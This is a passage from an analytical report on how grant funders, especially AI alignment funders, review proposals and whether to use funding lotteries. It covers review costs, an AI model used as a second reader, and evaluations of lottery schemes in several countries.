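More review would have been cheap compared with the grants. If there were 12 evaluators, as in 2025, and each spent 90 hours, they would have worked 1,080 hours on a round that recommended $63 million, or about $58,000 in grants per hour of review. At $150 an hour, doubling their time would cost $162,000, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the grant money. Finding enough people the funder trusts who can spare the time is probably harder than paying them.

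### What Lightcone Commons changes

Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone Infrastructure launched in 2026, uses the same basic algorithm but asks less of each evaluator. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, and a screening team sorts the applications first. Applicants must answer four questions and do not need a speculation grant first. Rounds close every three months instead of once a year. Several funders can take part, and when two want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

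The platform also pays for review directly. According to Lightcone Commons, evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that funders allocate on their advice, and the platform takes another 3 per cent. At its launch, the platform expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round, which would pay evaluators up to $400,000 in total, enough for about 2,700 hours at $150 an hour. But the fee depends on how much money evaluators attract, so it rewards persuading funders as well as judging projects correctly.

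Specialisation should produce better-informed reviews, but some proposals will get fewer of them. A project that falls between fields might have one reader or none, and a single reading has a reliability of only about 0.30 in the example. Funders could reduce this risk by asking a second evaluator to review any proposal near the line with only one reader.

Lightcone Commons had decided its first-round grants by mid-November 2026. It is too early to tell whether those grants are better than the ones the older procedure would have chosen. Funders could start to find out by having a few evaluators from each system judge the same sample of applications.

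### One manager and an AI second opinion

The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and help people find its flaws. Its only manager is an alignment researcher who had never made grants before. For its first round in 2026, the fund planned to give away $50,000 to $150,000. It received more than 100 applications by email, with a median request of $25,000.

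The manager read all the applications and rated about 75 per cent as not promising, 15 per cent as promising and 10 per cent as very promising. The policy was to spend serious time only on applications that were hard to classify, and to interview finalists the manager was still unsure about. This puts the effort near the funding line, in keeping with the calculation above.

A panel would have been hard to justify for grants of this size. A second or third review is worth about $275 (1.1 per cent of $25,000), which buys less than two hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. A single manager can also decide quickly and take responsibility for an unusual choice. But nobody else's judgment offsets the manager's mistakes, including any preference for researchers who share the manager's view of the subject.

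The manager used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a cheap second reader for 93 applications. Its rating matched the manager's in 73 per cent of cases, while a rule that rejected every application would have matched in about 75 per cent. In roughly a fifth of cases, one of the two saw promise and the other did not. After looking again, the manager switched to Claude's view on 13 per cent of all applications and kept the original view on about 7 per cent.

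This is weak evidence that AI review improves decisions. The manager wrote Claude's instructions and settled every disagreement, and Claude could see some of the manager's replies to applicants. No one has yet compared either set of ratings with results. The manager also thought Claude had been too generous to two academics whose applications cited the manager's work superficially and seemed to be largely AI-written. Running the same model ten times would cost little, but the ten ratings would probably share most of their errors, so the Spearman–Brown formula would greatly overstate the gain in reliability.

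Claude's ratings were more useful for showing the manager which applications to read again. A funder can use AI this way without letting it decide anything, and can test the method by also rereading a random sample of the applications on which the manager and the AI agreed. The fund has moved its second round to Lightcone Commons, where other evaluators can comment on the same applications, so the manager may also get some human second opinions.

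## Deciding whether a lottery is justified

Noisy reviews make the ranking of proposals near the funding line unreliable, but that alone does not justify a lottery. A funder that follows its best estimates will do at least as well on average as one that draws lots, however noisy those estimates are. A lottery therefore needs another justification, such as reducing work or making the decision fairer.

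### Why noise is not enough

Goldberg and colleagues prove this for a funder with a full probability model, meaning the funder knows the probability of every combination of true values and review scores. Once the reviews are in, the funder can calculate the expected value of every set of proposals it could fund. A lottery picks one of these sets at random, so its expected value is the average of theirs, weighted by each set's chance of being picked. At least one set must have an expected value at least as high as that average, and the funder can choose that set directly.

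Suppose two proposals compete for the last grant, and the funder estimates their worth at 1.35 and 1.30. A coin toss between them is worth 1.325 on average, so choosing the first proposal is slightly better, even though the second has an almost even chance of being the better one. If the two estimates were equal, a coin toss would be worth the same on average as choosing either proposal.

The proposals that rank highest after shrinkage still have the highest expected value, so the tendency of top-scoring proposals to disappoint doesn't support a lottery, although some arguments for lotteries start from it.

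The proof covers any goal that depends only on which proposals the funder picks and how good they turn out to be. A funder that wants variety can count it as part of a set's value and still choose the best set. The proof does not cover a lottery's effects on reviewers' workload, what applicants do before the deadline, whether they accept the result or what the funder can learn afterwards. It also assumes the model is right. A funder that can't put probabilities on its errors and wants to guard against the worst case may have a reason to randomise. Goldberg and colleagues designed a method called MERIT for that purpose.

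*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) lists some of the benefits that proponents of partial lotteries expect, including less arbitrary decisions near the funding cutoff, more high-risk research and less favouritism by reviewers. A funder can compare such benefits with the value it gives up by not following its ranking.

### What a lottery costs

The table shows the cost in the example round, where one unit is again the value of an average proposal.

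| Method | Winners' true value, in standard deviations above the mean | Value of the round | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the ranking | 1.05 | 30.5 | none |
| Fund the top 15 and draw 5 from the next 10 | 1.03 | 30.3 | 0.2 |
| Fund the top 10 and draw 10 from the next 20 | 0.98 | 29.8 | 0.7 |
| Draw 20 from the top 40 | 0.72 | 27.2 | 3.3 |
| Draw 20 from all 100 | 0 | 20.0 | 10.5 |

A proposal at the funding line is worth about 1.32 units, so drawing from the top 40 loses as much value as funding two and a half fewer grants. Funding the top ten and drawing from the next 20 loses about half a grant's worth. Halving the number of proposals in that draw reduces the loss to a quarter of its size, because fewer grants depend on chance and the competing proposals are closer in value.

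These losses depend on how well scores predict value. If the correlation were 0.09, as it was between scores and citations for NIH grants, drawing from the top 40 would lose only 0.4 units. A wide draw loses more if a few proposals are worth far more than the rest. In the earlier case where each standard deviation multiplies a proposal's value by 2.7, following the ranking yields about 46 units, while drawing from the top 40 yields about 35. Funding the top ten outright and drawing from the next 20 would yield about 44, so most of the loss comes from leaving the strongest proposals to chance.

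Goldberg and colleagues also compared selection methods on simulated reviews, using the Swiss National Science Foundation's model of reviewer error. The Swiss lottery picked about as many of the truly best proposals as a ranking from the same model. But single reviews in that simulation had a reliability of about 0.76, compared with 0.30 in the example round, so probably few proposals were close enough to enter the draw.

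*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* uses real review scores to estimate how much is lost by drawing at random instead of choosing by score. It covers 10,625 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10 per cent more papers each year, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have beaten a random draw by 6.6 percentile points in citations over the next two years. With room for only 1 per cent more, the gap would have been 10.7 points. Scores therefore helped to predict citations even among rejected papers. A sensible funder would draw only from proposals close to the line, so its loss should be smaller than these figures suggest. The estimates also leave out the three in ten rejected papers whose later citations could not be found.

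### Saving reviewers' time

A lottery saves work only if reviewers stop earlier than they would without one. *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), describes a process in which reviewers sort proposals into those the funder should, could or should not fund, and a lottery decides among the middle group. The guide warns that reviewers may not spend less time overall, since they still have to read every proposal to sort it. The saving comes from not having to rank or argue about the middle group.

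Debating a close ranking may achieve little. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* cites an experiment in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores agreed no better after discussion than the averages of their members' earlier scores had. A funder can skip the discussion without drawing lots, by following the average scores it already has. This takes no longer than a draw and avoids the draw's loss of 0.7 units. A draw saves time only if reviewers would insist on debating a close ranking but would accept a result decided by chance.

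The average grant at grantmaking.ai is $30,000, so losing about half a grant would cost about $15,700. To make up for that, the draw would have to save more than 100 hours of work at $150 an hour. A large panel might spend that long on its close cases, but a fund with one manager has no panel meeting to avoid. At the Alignment Project, where the average grant is £450,000, the same draw would cost about £235,000, far more than a few days of discussion would.

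A funder can save more by holding the draw before the review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* links a draw of this kind in Germany to lower estimated costs. Suppose the funder in the example picks 50 of the 100 proposals at random and then has reviewers choose the best 20. The round is worth 27.2 units, the same as drawing 20 from the top 40, because on average it doesn't matter whether the draw halves the pool before or after the review. But the early draw needs 150 reviews instead of 300.

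Even so, an early draw is a poor way to save reviews. If the funder gave every proposal a single review and followed the ranking, the round would be worth 27.7 units and need only 100 reviews. The best argument for an early draw is that it can spare the losers from writing a full proposal.

### Saving applicants' time

Applicants do most of the work in a typical round. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018) cites an estimate that they bore 85 per cent of the total cost of the 2009 Australian medical research round. In the 2012 round, applicants spent an average of 38 working days on each new proposal and about 550 working years on all the proposals together. At the researchers' salaries, that time was worth 14 per cent of the funding budget.

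Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, explain how a lottery could reduce the research time lost to writing proposals. In their model, projects differ in value, and each researcher decides how much work to put into a proposal. More work improves the chance of a grant but takes time from research. Strong proposals are easier to write for good projects, so the contest helps the funder find good projects. But applicants compete against one another, so when there are few grants they must work harder for the same chance. In the extreme case of perfect reviewers and one grant among many applicants, the research lost to proposal writing cancels out the whole value of the grant.

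In a partial lottery, researchers compete only to qualify for the draw. If 40 of 100 applicants qualify and 20 of them win, qualifying is worth half as much as a guaranteed grant, so applicants have reason to put in only half as much work. The standard they must reach is also lower than if the top 20 were funded outright. Gross and Bergstrom show that the net benefit per grant then depends on how many proposals qualify, not how many win. A round in which 40 per cent qualify and 20 per cent win is therefore as efficient per grant as one that funds 40 per cent outright.

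The next table applies their formulas to a round with money for 20 per cent of applicants. It uses their illustrative figures, in which the best possible project is worth 1, and assumes that reviewers judge perfectly.

| Average per grant | Fund the best 20 per cent | Draw from the best 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the funded project | 0.776 | 0.684 |
| Research lost to writing proposals | 0.575 | 0.415 |
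| Net benefit | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The lottery funds worse projects but does better overall because applicants waste less time. The result is sensitive to how much they waste, and Gross and Bergstrom did not take their figures from data. In the table, the waste in the contest equals about three quarters of the value of the research it funds. The Australian figure of 14 per cent of the budget suggests that the waste is usually much smaller, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

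Noisy reviews also reduce how much effort a lottery can save, because applicants already gain little from the final weeks of polishing if reviewers can't tell a very good proposal from an excellent one. The model describes long-standing competitions, in which applicants have learned how much effort is worthwhile. Applicants to a new fund's first lottery may not react the same way. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, cites a study in which applicants spent as long on their proposals after a funder introduced a lottery as before.

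Alignment applications are often much shorter than Australian medical ones, but the time spent on them can still be worth a lot compared with the money available. If each of the 581 applications to grantmaking.ai took ten hours and applicants' time was worth $50 an hour, the applicants spent about $290,000 worth of time competing for $1 million. An alignment funder should care about this because many applicants would otherwise have spent that time on research the funder wants done.

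Shorter applications are an alternative, but they may not save applicants time. Gross and Bergstrom report that when the Australian council halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them. They also note that a two-stage process at the US National Science Foundation did little to reduce applicants' total workload. The Alignment Project's two stages did spare about 700 applicants from writing a full proposal. Funders can also avoid open contests by looking for promising researchers themselves, as Coefficient Giving mostly does, or by rewarding finished work. Both methods could favour people who are already well known.

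AI writing tools weaken the model's case for a lottery. They reduce the time each proposal takes, so a lottery would prevent less waste. They may also make it almost as easy to write a strong proposal about a bad idea as about a good one. If qualifying for a draw takes little effort, more people may enter weak projects, which reviewers will have to screen out.

### Correcting a shared bias

Some proponents hope that a draw will offset biases that reviewers share, such as one against innovative work. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* describes an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which reviewers gave the highest scores to proposals with about half of their key terms new to the field's literature. Scores fell steeply when more than 70 per cent were new.

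A lottery adds no bias of its own, but it draws from a pool that biased reviewers have chosen. Suppose 20 of the 100 proposals in the example round take an unconventional approach. They are as good as the others on average, but every reviewer marks them down by one point. Without the bias, about four of the 20 winners would be unconventional.

| Method | Unconventional winners, on average | Value of the round |
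|---|---|---|
| Follow the biased ranking | 1.4 | 30.2 |
| Draw 20 from the top 40 of the biased ranking | 1.9 | 27.0 |
| Reserve four grants for the best unconventional proposals | 4 | 30.5 |

The draw corrects only a small part of the bias, because most of the unconventional proposals never reach the top 40. It also loses far more value than the bias did. Reserving four grants solves the problem completely without randomness.

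The funder might be mistaken about the bias. If the reviewers were right that the unconventional proposals were a point worse, reserving the grants would lose about one unit, which is still much less than the wide draw would lose.

To reserve grants, a funder has to know which proposals its reviewers are likely to undervalue. Alignment funders could define some categories in advance, such as work by first-time applicants or methods they have never funded. A lottery has the advantage over reserved grants when a funder suspects its reviewers of bias but can't say against whom. Even then, it improves the average grant only if the higher-scoring proposals in the lottery tend to be less valuable than the lower-scoring ones. If bias only makes scores less informative, the higher-scoring proposal still has the higher expected value.

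### Funding a wider range of ideas

The most developed argument for randomness concerns the progress of a whole field over many years. If every funder backs projects close to past successes, nobody may find better approaches elsewhere. Avin simulated this on a grid. Each square is a possible project, neighbouring squares are similar projects, and a square's height represents its importance. Scientists spend two to seven years on a project and then propose the most important one next to it, while newcomers propose projects at random places. The funder can support about one in five scientists at a time.

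In Avin's simulation, peer review funded the most important projects that reviewers could see, but they could see only those within two steps of earlier work. A lottery picked at random from all candidates. A third method, "triage", gave half the grants to the best projects that reviewers could see and the other half by lottery to projects they couldn't see. After 50 simulated years on grids of 100 by 100 squares or larger, the lottery and triage had both produced much more important research than peer review. The lottery still beat peer review when reviewers could see three steps, and triage did so even when they could see four or five.

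Good areas run out in the simulation because a finished project has no further value and a major discovery makes similar projects less valuable. A major discovery also opens a new area somewhere else, so a funder that stays close to earlier work misses most of the new opportunities.

Peer review in Avin's model can't fund an unfamiliar project at all, whereas real reviewers sometimes do. The lottery helps by reaching unfamiliar areas, but Avin did not test a non-random rule that does the same, such as a separate panel for new approaches. All the scientists in the model are equally able, so the lottery never does worse by funding a weak one. Avin warns against setting policy directly from a single idealised model.

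Sakamoto changed two of Avin's assumptions, letting the funder divide some of its money equally among all scientists, as universities do with basic research budgets, and varying how many newcomers arrive from other fields. Avin's newcomers always propose projects at random places, but people who train in a field usually start with projects like their teachers'.

When all newcomers came from outside, lotteries and equal shares did about equally well, and the best results came from distributing 60 to 80 per cent of the money by competition. When no newcomers came from outside, equal shares did better than a lottery except in the very short run. A small, steady income let scientists with unusual projects stay long enough to find something, whereas a lottery soon pushed most of them out. Equal shares did clearly better when fewer than a fifth of newcomers came from outside, and the lottery did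 slightly better when more did.

Alignment research is young and attracts many people from other fields, so Avin's assumptions probably suit it better than they suit most sciences. But no one has measured how far alignment reviewers can "see", which determines whether a lottery does best. Equal shares are often impractical for a project funder. Splitting grantmaking.ai's $1 million equally would have given each of the 581 applicants about $1,700, or each of the 91 endorsed projects about $11,000, which might have paid for a first test of some ideas.

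Models that favour lotteries often compare them with poor alternatives. In a simulation of company promotions by Alessandro Pluchino and colleagues, promoting people at random worked better than promoting the best performers. But the result depended on assuming that performance in the old job did not predict performance in the new one. Promoting the best workers then removed them from jobs they did well, with no benefit elsewhere. Under the same assumption, promoting the worst workers worked better still, so random promotion was not the best policy. Other models measure success by how many talented people get ahead rather than by the total good that the money does.

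These models show that a lottery can beat a reasonable-looking rule. This is most likely when the options are about equally good, or when each grant affects later opportunities in ways the funder can't work out. If a lottery beats a funder's usual method in a simulation or a trial, the funder should find out why, because it may then be able to design a non-random rule that does better than both.

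One such rule is a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal that the others would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has let reviewers in one programme do this since 2017. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* tested the rule on the rejected conference papers by selecting those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after adjusting for the average score. When 10 per cent more papers could be accepted, this did about as well as a lottery and 7.75 percentile points worse than choosing the papers with the highest average scores.

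That finding is a reason not to read too much into a single high score, but it doesn't test golden tickets themselves. A reviewer with only one ticket might use it because they know something the score doesn't reflect. The study also measured average citations, whereas golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs. The paper cites more encouraging evidence from ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose programme directors tend to choose proposals that divide reviewers. Their choices did not significantly reduce short-term project performance. Alignment funders already use similar methods when they give regranters their own budgets or let an S-process evaluator back a project that others dislike.

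### Treating applicants fairly

If a funder can't tell two proposals apart, giving both applicants the same chance is arguably fairer than choosing between them by a third of a point. Avin argues that panels already choose almost at random in the middle of their list, at greater expense and without admitting it. But the order in the example round is noisy rather than random, since the ten proposals just above the line beat the ten just below it in more than 60 per cent of pairs. Applicants just above the line could reasonably object if the funder ignored that order.

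Fairness therefore supports a narrow draw much better than a wide one. If the funder in the example draws 20 winners from the top 40, there is about a one in four chance that the 40th-ranked proposal will win and the first-ranked one will lose, which few applicants would consider fair. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* argues that lotteries make sense only after an evaluation, and warns that giving less weight to peer review could damage public trust and frustrate researchers who want decisions based on merit.

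How much this reason matters depends on the funder. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute has to justify its decisions to applicants and taxpayers, while a private donor may care only about results. But alignment is a small field in which reviewers and applicants often know one another, so rejected applicants may suspect favouritism even when there is none. A public draw among borderline proposals would show that nobody chose a friend at that stage, although reviewers could still favour friends when deciding who qualifies. Hiding applicants' names and excluding reviewers with conflicts of interest would protect the earlier stage too, at least when the proposal doesn't reveal its author.

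The funder may also have to persuade its reviewers to accept a lottery. CoARA notes that some reviewers find this hard because it means admitting they can't identify the best proposals. It also points out that a draw doesn't help people who never apply, and that a single small draw can produce a less diverse group of winners by chance.

### Learning what grants achieve

A funder that follows both the winners and losers of a draw can estimate what its grants changed. This could be valuable in alignment, where funders know little about how much of the work they pay for would have happened anyway. Because the comparison concerns marginal grants, the estimate would also help a funder decide whether to raise or lower its quality bar.

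One round of the example would teach the funder little. A draw with ten winners and ten losers would reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.3 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people in each group, or seven such rounds. At 0.7 units a round, the lotteries would give up the equivalent of between three and four grants out of 140. That loss seems reasonable for learning what marginal grants achieve, and several funders could share it by drawing lots in the same way and pooling their results.

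A larger round could give an answer sooner. If grantmaking.ai had drawn its 33 winners at random from the 91 endorsed projects, it could have checked a year later what share of the winners and of the 58 losers were working full time on alignment. If the shares were 75 per cent of winners and 45 per cent of losers, a comparison of that size would probably have detected the difference. But the draw would have ignored any real differences in quality among the 91 projects.

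Some applicants who lose the draw will find money elsewhere, which reduces the difference in results between winners and losers. The comparison still measures what the funder's own grants add in a field with other donors. But a small difference could mean either that grants achieve little or that good projects find another funder, so the funder should ask losers whether they found other funding. It also has to keep in touch with them to measure their results, and should decide before the draw which results it will measure.

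A funder can try to measure the effect of funding without a lottery by comparing proposals just above the funding line with those just below it. But these proposals differ in score as well as funding, and separating the two effects takes many more proposals than a lottery does. Of a lottery's benefits, a measure of funding's effect is the hardest to get by non-random methods, and a funder gets it only if it follows up both the funded and the unfunded proposals.

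## What trials of funding lotteries have found

Funders of health research, basic science and the humanities have awarded grants by lottery, and several have published evaluations. Reports on these schemes often treat four separate questions as one: whether people accept a lottery, what it costs, who gets the money, and how good the resulting research is. None of the evaluations below has randomised evidence comparing a lottery with a panel on any of these questions. The only randomised result, from New Zealand, measures how winning a grant affects a researcher.

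| Scheme | What it funds | Where the draw comes in | What the evaluators compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer Grants, New Zealand | Exploratory health research, NZ$150,000 over three years | Among all proposals that pass review | Winners and losers of the draw |
| British Academy small grants, UK | Humanities and social sciences, up to £10,000 over two years | Among all proposals that pass review | Applicants and winners before and after the change |
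| 1000 Ideas, Austria | High-risk basic research, up to about €175,000 over two years | Among good proposals that the jury does not fund outright | Funded and unfunded applicants, and a conventional scheme |
| Freiraum, Germany | University teaching projects, up to €400,000 over two years | Before review | Years with and without a draw |
| Experiment!, Germany | Bold ideas in the natural, life and technical sciences | Alongside the jury's own choices | Grants before and after the change |
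| University of Leeds, UK | Projects to improve research culture, £10,000 to £50,000 | Among proposals just short of full marks | Two rounds, one with a draw |

### The effect of winning in New Zealand

The Health Research Council of New Zealand asks reviewers two yes-or-no questions about each Explorer application: whether the research could be transformative, and whether it is exploratory but viable. If most reviewers answer yes to both, the application enters the draw (Barnett, 2025, *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*).

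Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers (95 per cent credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and were cited at 1.06 times the rate (0.79 to 1.43). The data are therefore compatible with a grant cutting publications by a third or raising them by 39 per cent. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, called the results inconclusive but the study "an important proof-of-concept", according to the University of Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre.

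The main problem is the small sample. The Volkswagen Foundation, which looked at the scheme when planning its own lottery, noted that New Zealand had chosen only three to 11 grants a year by lot. Judging by the width of the interval, the team would have needed about 700 researchers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent rise in publications. The grants also last three years, so some of the resulting papers may have appeared after the follow-up ended. Applicants who lost the draw may have found other funding, which would further narrow the gap in publications between them and the winners.

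Comparing winners with losers measures only the effect of the money, so even a precise version of this study could not show whether a lottery chooses projects as well as a panel does. If each grant raises a researcher's output by 20 per cent, winners will outperform losers by 20 per cent whether or not a panel could have picked out the best proposals in the draw. The New Zealand result is therefore no evidence against lotteries, and a large positive effect would have been evidence for making more grants rather than for awarding them by lottery.

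### Who applies and who wins

Lotteries seem to attract more applicants. The British Academy received about 600 applications a round for its small grants before it introduced a draw in 2022. It received more than 1,100 in the latest round covered by its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The academy puts the overall rise at about 70 per cent. Around 60 per cent of applicants pass the quality threshold and enter the draw.

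Barnett and Clarke are analysing the trial with the academy. In a July 2025 conference paper, *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond compared applications for the small grants with those for the academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships, before and after the switch. This design, called difference-in-differences, subtracts any growth shared by the schemes. They estimate that the small grants gained about 500 extra applicants a year. AI writing tools probably can't explain the increase, because they would have made it easier to apply for the fellowships too. The estimate assumes that the schemes would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is uncertain because a £10,000 grant and a fellowship attract different people.

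The share of applicants who were of Asian or Asian British heritage also rose, from 13 to 19 per cent, and their share of winners rose from 11 to 17 per cent. If their success rate relative to other applicants had stayed at its pre-2022 level, the increase in applicants alone would have raised their share of grants to about 16 per cent. The draw itself can account for only about one point of the six-point rise in their share of winners.

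Earlier figures suggest a larger role for the draw. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), non-white researchers rose from 25 to 35 per cent of applicants and from 19 to 34 per cent of winners. Their share of awards, once well below their share of applicants, came to almost match it. The two sets of figures cover different groups and possibly different rounds. A fair draw gives everyone in it the same chance, so any remaining gap in success rates must come from the quality threshold or from luck.

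Hetan Shah, the academy's chief executive, told the magazine that he had not expected the lottery to change who applied. He said that people who had ruled themselves out now saw the academy as open to them. If he is right, a funder might get a similar effect by advertising more widely or saying plainly that it welcomes newcomers. No one has tested whether the lottery has any effect beyond that of such a message.

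Freiraum, run by Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, draws lots before reviewers read anything. In 2024, 6,033 people sent in a short outline, the lottery chose 500 of them to submit full proposals, and 152 received grants. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* compares the 2024 round with 2022, when the foundation had no lottery. The share of women rose from 40.8 to 45.1 per cent among applicants and from 38.0 to 47.4 per cent among grant winners. The estimated rise among winners is imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 18 percentage points.

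The comparison year, 2022, was unusual because the foundation accepted proposals in order of arrival and closed the portal once it had 600. That favoured people who could drop other work and write quickly, so women may have gained from the end of first-come, first-served submission rather than from the lottery. Adding a lottery to a scheme that already has an ordinary deadline might produce no such gain.

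The Volkswagen Foundation added a draw to its Experiment! scheme in 2017. Röbbecke and Simon (2018), in *Originality and quality through partially randomised methods*, set out a plan to study the scheme until 2022. Their final report found that the draw could increase diversity and reduce the risk of bias, according to the Foundation. The study compared the scheme before and after the change, with no second scheme to show what would have happened anyway, so it is weaker evidence than the British Academy analysis.

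### What the Austrian evaluation shows about novelty and risk

The Austrian Science Fund created the 1000 Ideas programme for research too speculative to win ordinary grants. The programme made 107 grants from 1,135 applications between 2020 and 2025. Reviewers do not see applicants' names or CVs. An international jury picks some proposals for immediate funding, and the fund's board then draws a similar number by lot from the others that the jury considers worthy.

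Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, conclude that the lottery made past citations matter less and novelty matter more. Their figures do not support this well. Among proposals in the draw, applicants whose past citations were one standard deviation higher were 16 percentage points less likely to win. Applicants whose earlier papers were one standard deviation higher on a measure of unusual field combinations were about 10 percentage points more likely to win. But a fair draw can't favour either kind of applicant. If the board ran it properly, these patterns came from luck or from how the evaluators assembled their data, which left out some repeat applications. The evaluators call the results indicative because few proposals reached the draw.

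Reviewers also relied little on applicants' past citations, so the lottery could do little to reduce that reliance. Outside the draw, a one-standard-deviation difference in citations changed the chance of funding by only 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. This may be because reviewers could not see who had applied. They did seem to disfavour applicants with unusual combinations of fields. Each standard deviation of unusualness was associated with a 2-percentage-point lower chance of funding, when only about 9 per cent of all applications succeeded. A lottery can offset that tendency only at the last step of selection.

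The evaluation also found that results varied more among 1000 Ideas grantees than in the fund's main scheme, as one would hope if a funder is taking more risks. After adjusting for researchers' earlier records and general trends, the standard deviation of citation impact was 3.01 for 1000 Ideas grantees and 2.45 for main-scheme grantees. Vingre and colleagues attribute the wider spread to how the programme funds research, because they found no statistically significant difference between the two schemes' unfunded applicants. But the standard deviations for those applicants were 2.97 and 2.52, a gap about four fifths as large as the one between grantees. A simpler explanation is that 1000 Ideas attracts researchers whose results vary more.

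In a survey of grantees, 21 per cent said their original approach had failed in some way, 34 per cent said it had not, and 45 per cent were still working on their projects. The failure rate was therefore about 38 per cent among those who could answer. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre reports that about a quarter of grantees missed their original objectives. Many said they had learned something useful from the failure, but grantees have an obvious reason to say so.

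The jury may be better than the draw at finding risky projects. Of the applicants it funded outright, 57 per cent strongly agreed that their idea had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46 per cent of those in the draw and 40 per cent of those it rejected. Only 30 people in the first group and 39 in the second answered, so the difference between those two groups could be chance. Still, the results give no sign that the jury was avoiding risk and needed a lottery to correct this.

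Nearly all these comparisons concern the whole programme, which combines a draw with anonymous review, small grants and an explicit tolerance of failure, so they can't show which feature made a difference. Grantees also reported €47.5 million in later funding, compared with €16.3 million spent on the programme. Comparing them with applicants who lost the draw would show how much of that money the grants helped to bring in, though each group would be small.

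### Whether lotteries save work

The largest estimated saving, 68 per cent, comes from Freiraum. The researchers put the cost of the 2024 lottery round at €4.2 million, counting the time of applicants, reviewers and staff. They then simulated an ordinary round, in which people submit full proposals straight away, and estimated that it would have cost €13.1 million. The simulation depends on how many applicants said they would have written a full proposal without the draw, and only about one in six answered the survey.

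The outlines could be no longer than 1,500 characters, but applicants and their colleagues reported spending an average of 10.7 hours on each. Over 6,033 outlines, that is about 65,000 hours, roughly twice the 33,000 hours spent on the 461 full proposals. The foundation checked the outlines only for eligibility and duplicates before the draw, so most of this effort could not improve anyone's chances. A funder using the same method could ask for just a name, an institution and a sentence about the topic, but it would have to expect even more entries.

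The 68 per cent figure would not apply to a funder that already starts with short applications, as the Alignment Project does. Replacing the first reading of those applications with a draw would save staff time but lose whatever staff learn from reading them.

There is only weak evidence that a lottery saves work when the draw comes after review. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram) describes a University of Leeds round in which reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each proposal. Of 26 new proposals, 14 failed, six passed every question and received funding, and six entered a draw for the one remaining grant. Four of the seven reviewers who gave their views said they had spent as long as they would have in a traditional round, and the other three had too little experience to compare. The organisers found the round easier to run, with 14 reviewers instead of 20 and no missing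 reviews, but they had also cut reviewers per proposal from three to two.

Higher demand can cancel out the reviewing time that a lottery saves. At the British Academy, assessors now read about 1,100 applications in a round instead of 600. Their total workload has grown unless each assessment takes less than 55 per cent of the time it used to. The academy's partners say the trial has reduced the burden on reviewers, but the trial's published results do not include the hours reviewers spent.

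Applicants do not seem to put in less effort either, contrary to the contest model's prediction. Vingre and colleagues report that 75 per cent of applicants in New Zealand said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application. Most Austrian applicants who answered the same question also said it had no effect. But only 60 per cent of Austrian grantees and 48 per cent of unfunded applicants had known about the draw when they applied. Applicants might adjust their effort over several rounds if a funder made the odds clear.

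### How applicants and reviewers react

The survey results depend heavily on whom the researchers asked.

| Scheme | Group | View of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer Grants | Applicants | 63 per cent in favour, 25 per cent against |
| 1000 Ideas | Grantees | 81 per cent found it acceptable for this scheme |
| 1000 Ideas | Unfunded applicants | 57 per cent found it acceptable for this scheme |
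| Freiraum | Applicants | 50 per cent preferred it, 48 per cent preferred ordinary review |
| Freiraum | Reviewers | 52 per cent preferred it, 48 per cent preferred ordinary review |

The New Zealand figures come from a survey by Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Applicants there wanted the council to exclude ineligible proposals and fund outstanding ones directly, so that the draw would choose only among equally good proposals. According to Barnett, people who had won at random were more supportive than others. Winners in Austria are also more positive, and one successful applicant at Leeds said that losing would have made them very negative about the process. A funder that surveys only its grantees will therefore overestimate support.

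Among Freiraum's applicants, 84 per cent favoured the lottery for the work it saved, but only 35 per cent thought it fairer than ordinary review, and 25 per cent expected it to fund better projects. They were also comparing it with a hypothetical scheme in which everyone wrote a full proposal and 4 per cent won. Their even split is not strong support for the lottery, because the alternative offered such poor odds.

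Quality is the most common worry in Austria too. About half of grantees and half of unfunded applicants thought a draw increased the risk of funding poor projects, and 22 per cent of grantees and 30 per cent of unfunded applicants thought a grant won this way brought less prestige. Anonymous review was much more popular, with 97 per cent of grantees and 85 per cent of unfunded applicants finding it acceptable. A funder mainly concerned about favouritism could try anonymous review first. The Volkswagen Foundation's *High level of acceptance for project selection by lot* presents Experiment! favourably, but Vingre and colleagues note that people involved in that scheme had the same concerns about quality and reputation.

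Only 12 applicants replied to the Leeds study, too few to estimate how common any view is, but it shows what can go wrong. Three of the 12 said the draw had put them off applying. One reviewer was unhappy because the proposals they thought best had lost to others they thought merely good enough. Reviewers also disliked having to answer yes or no, and one realised that every extra proposal they passed would reduce the chances of the rest. Reviewers who think this way may start to ration their approvals, which would turn the threshold into a ranking.

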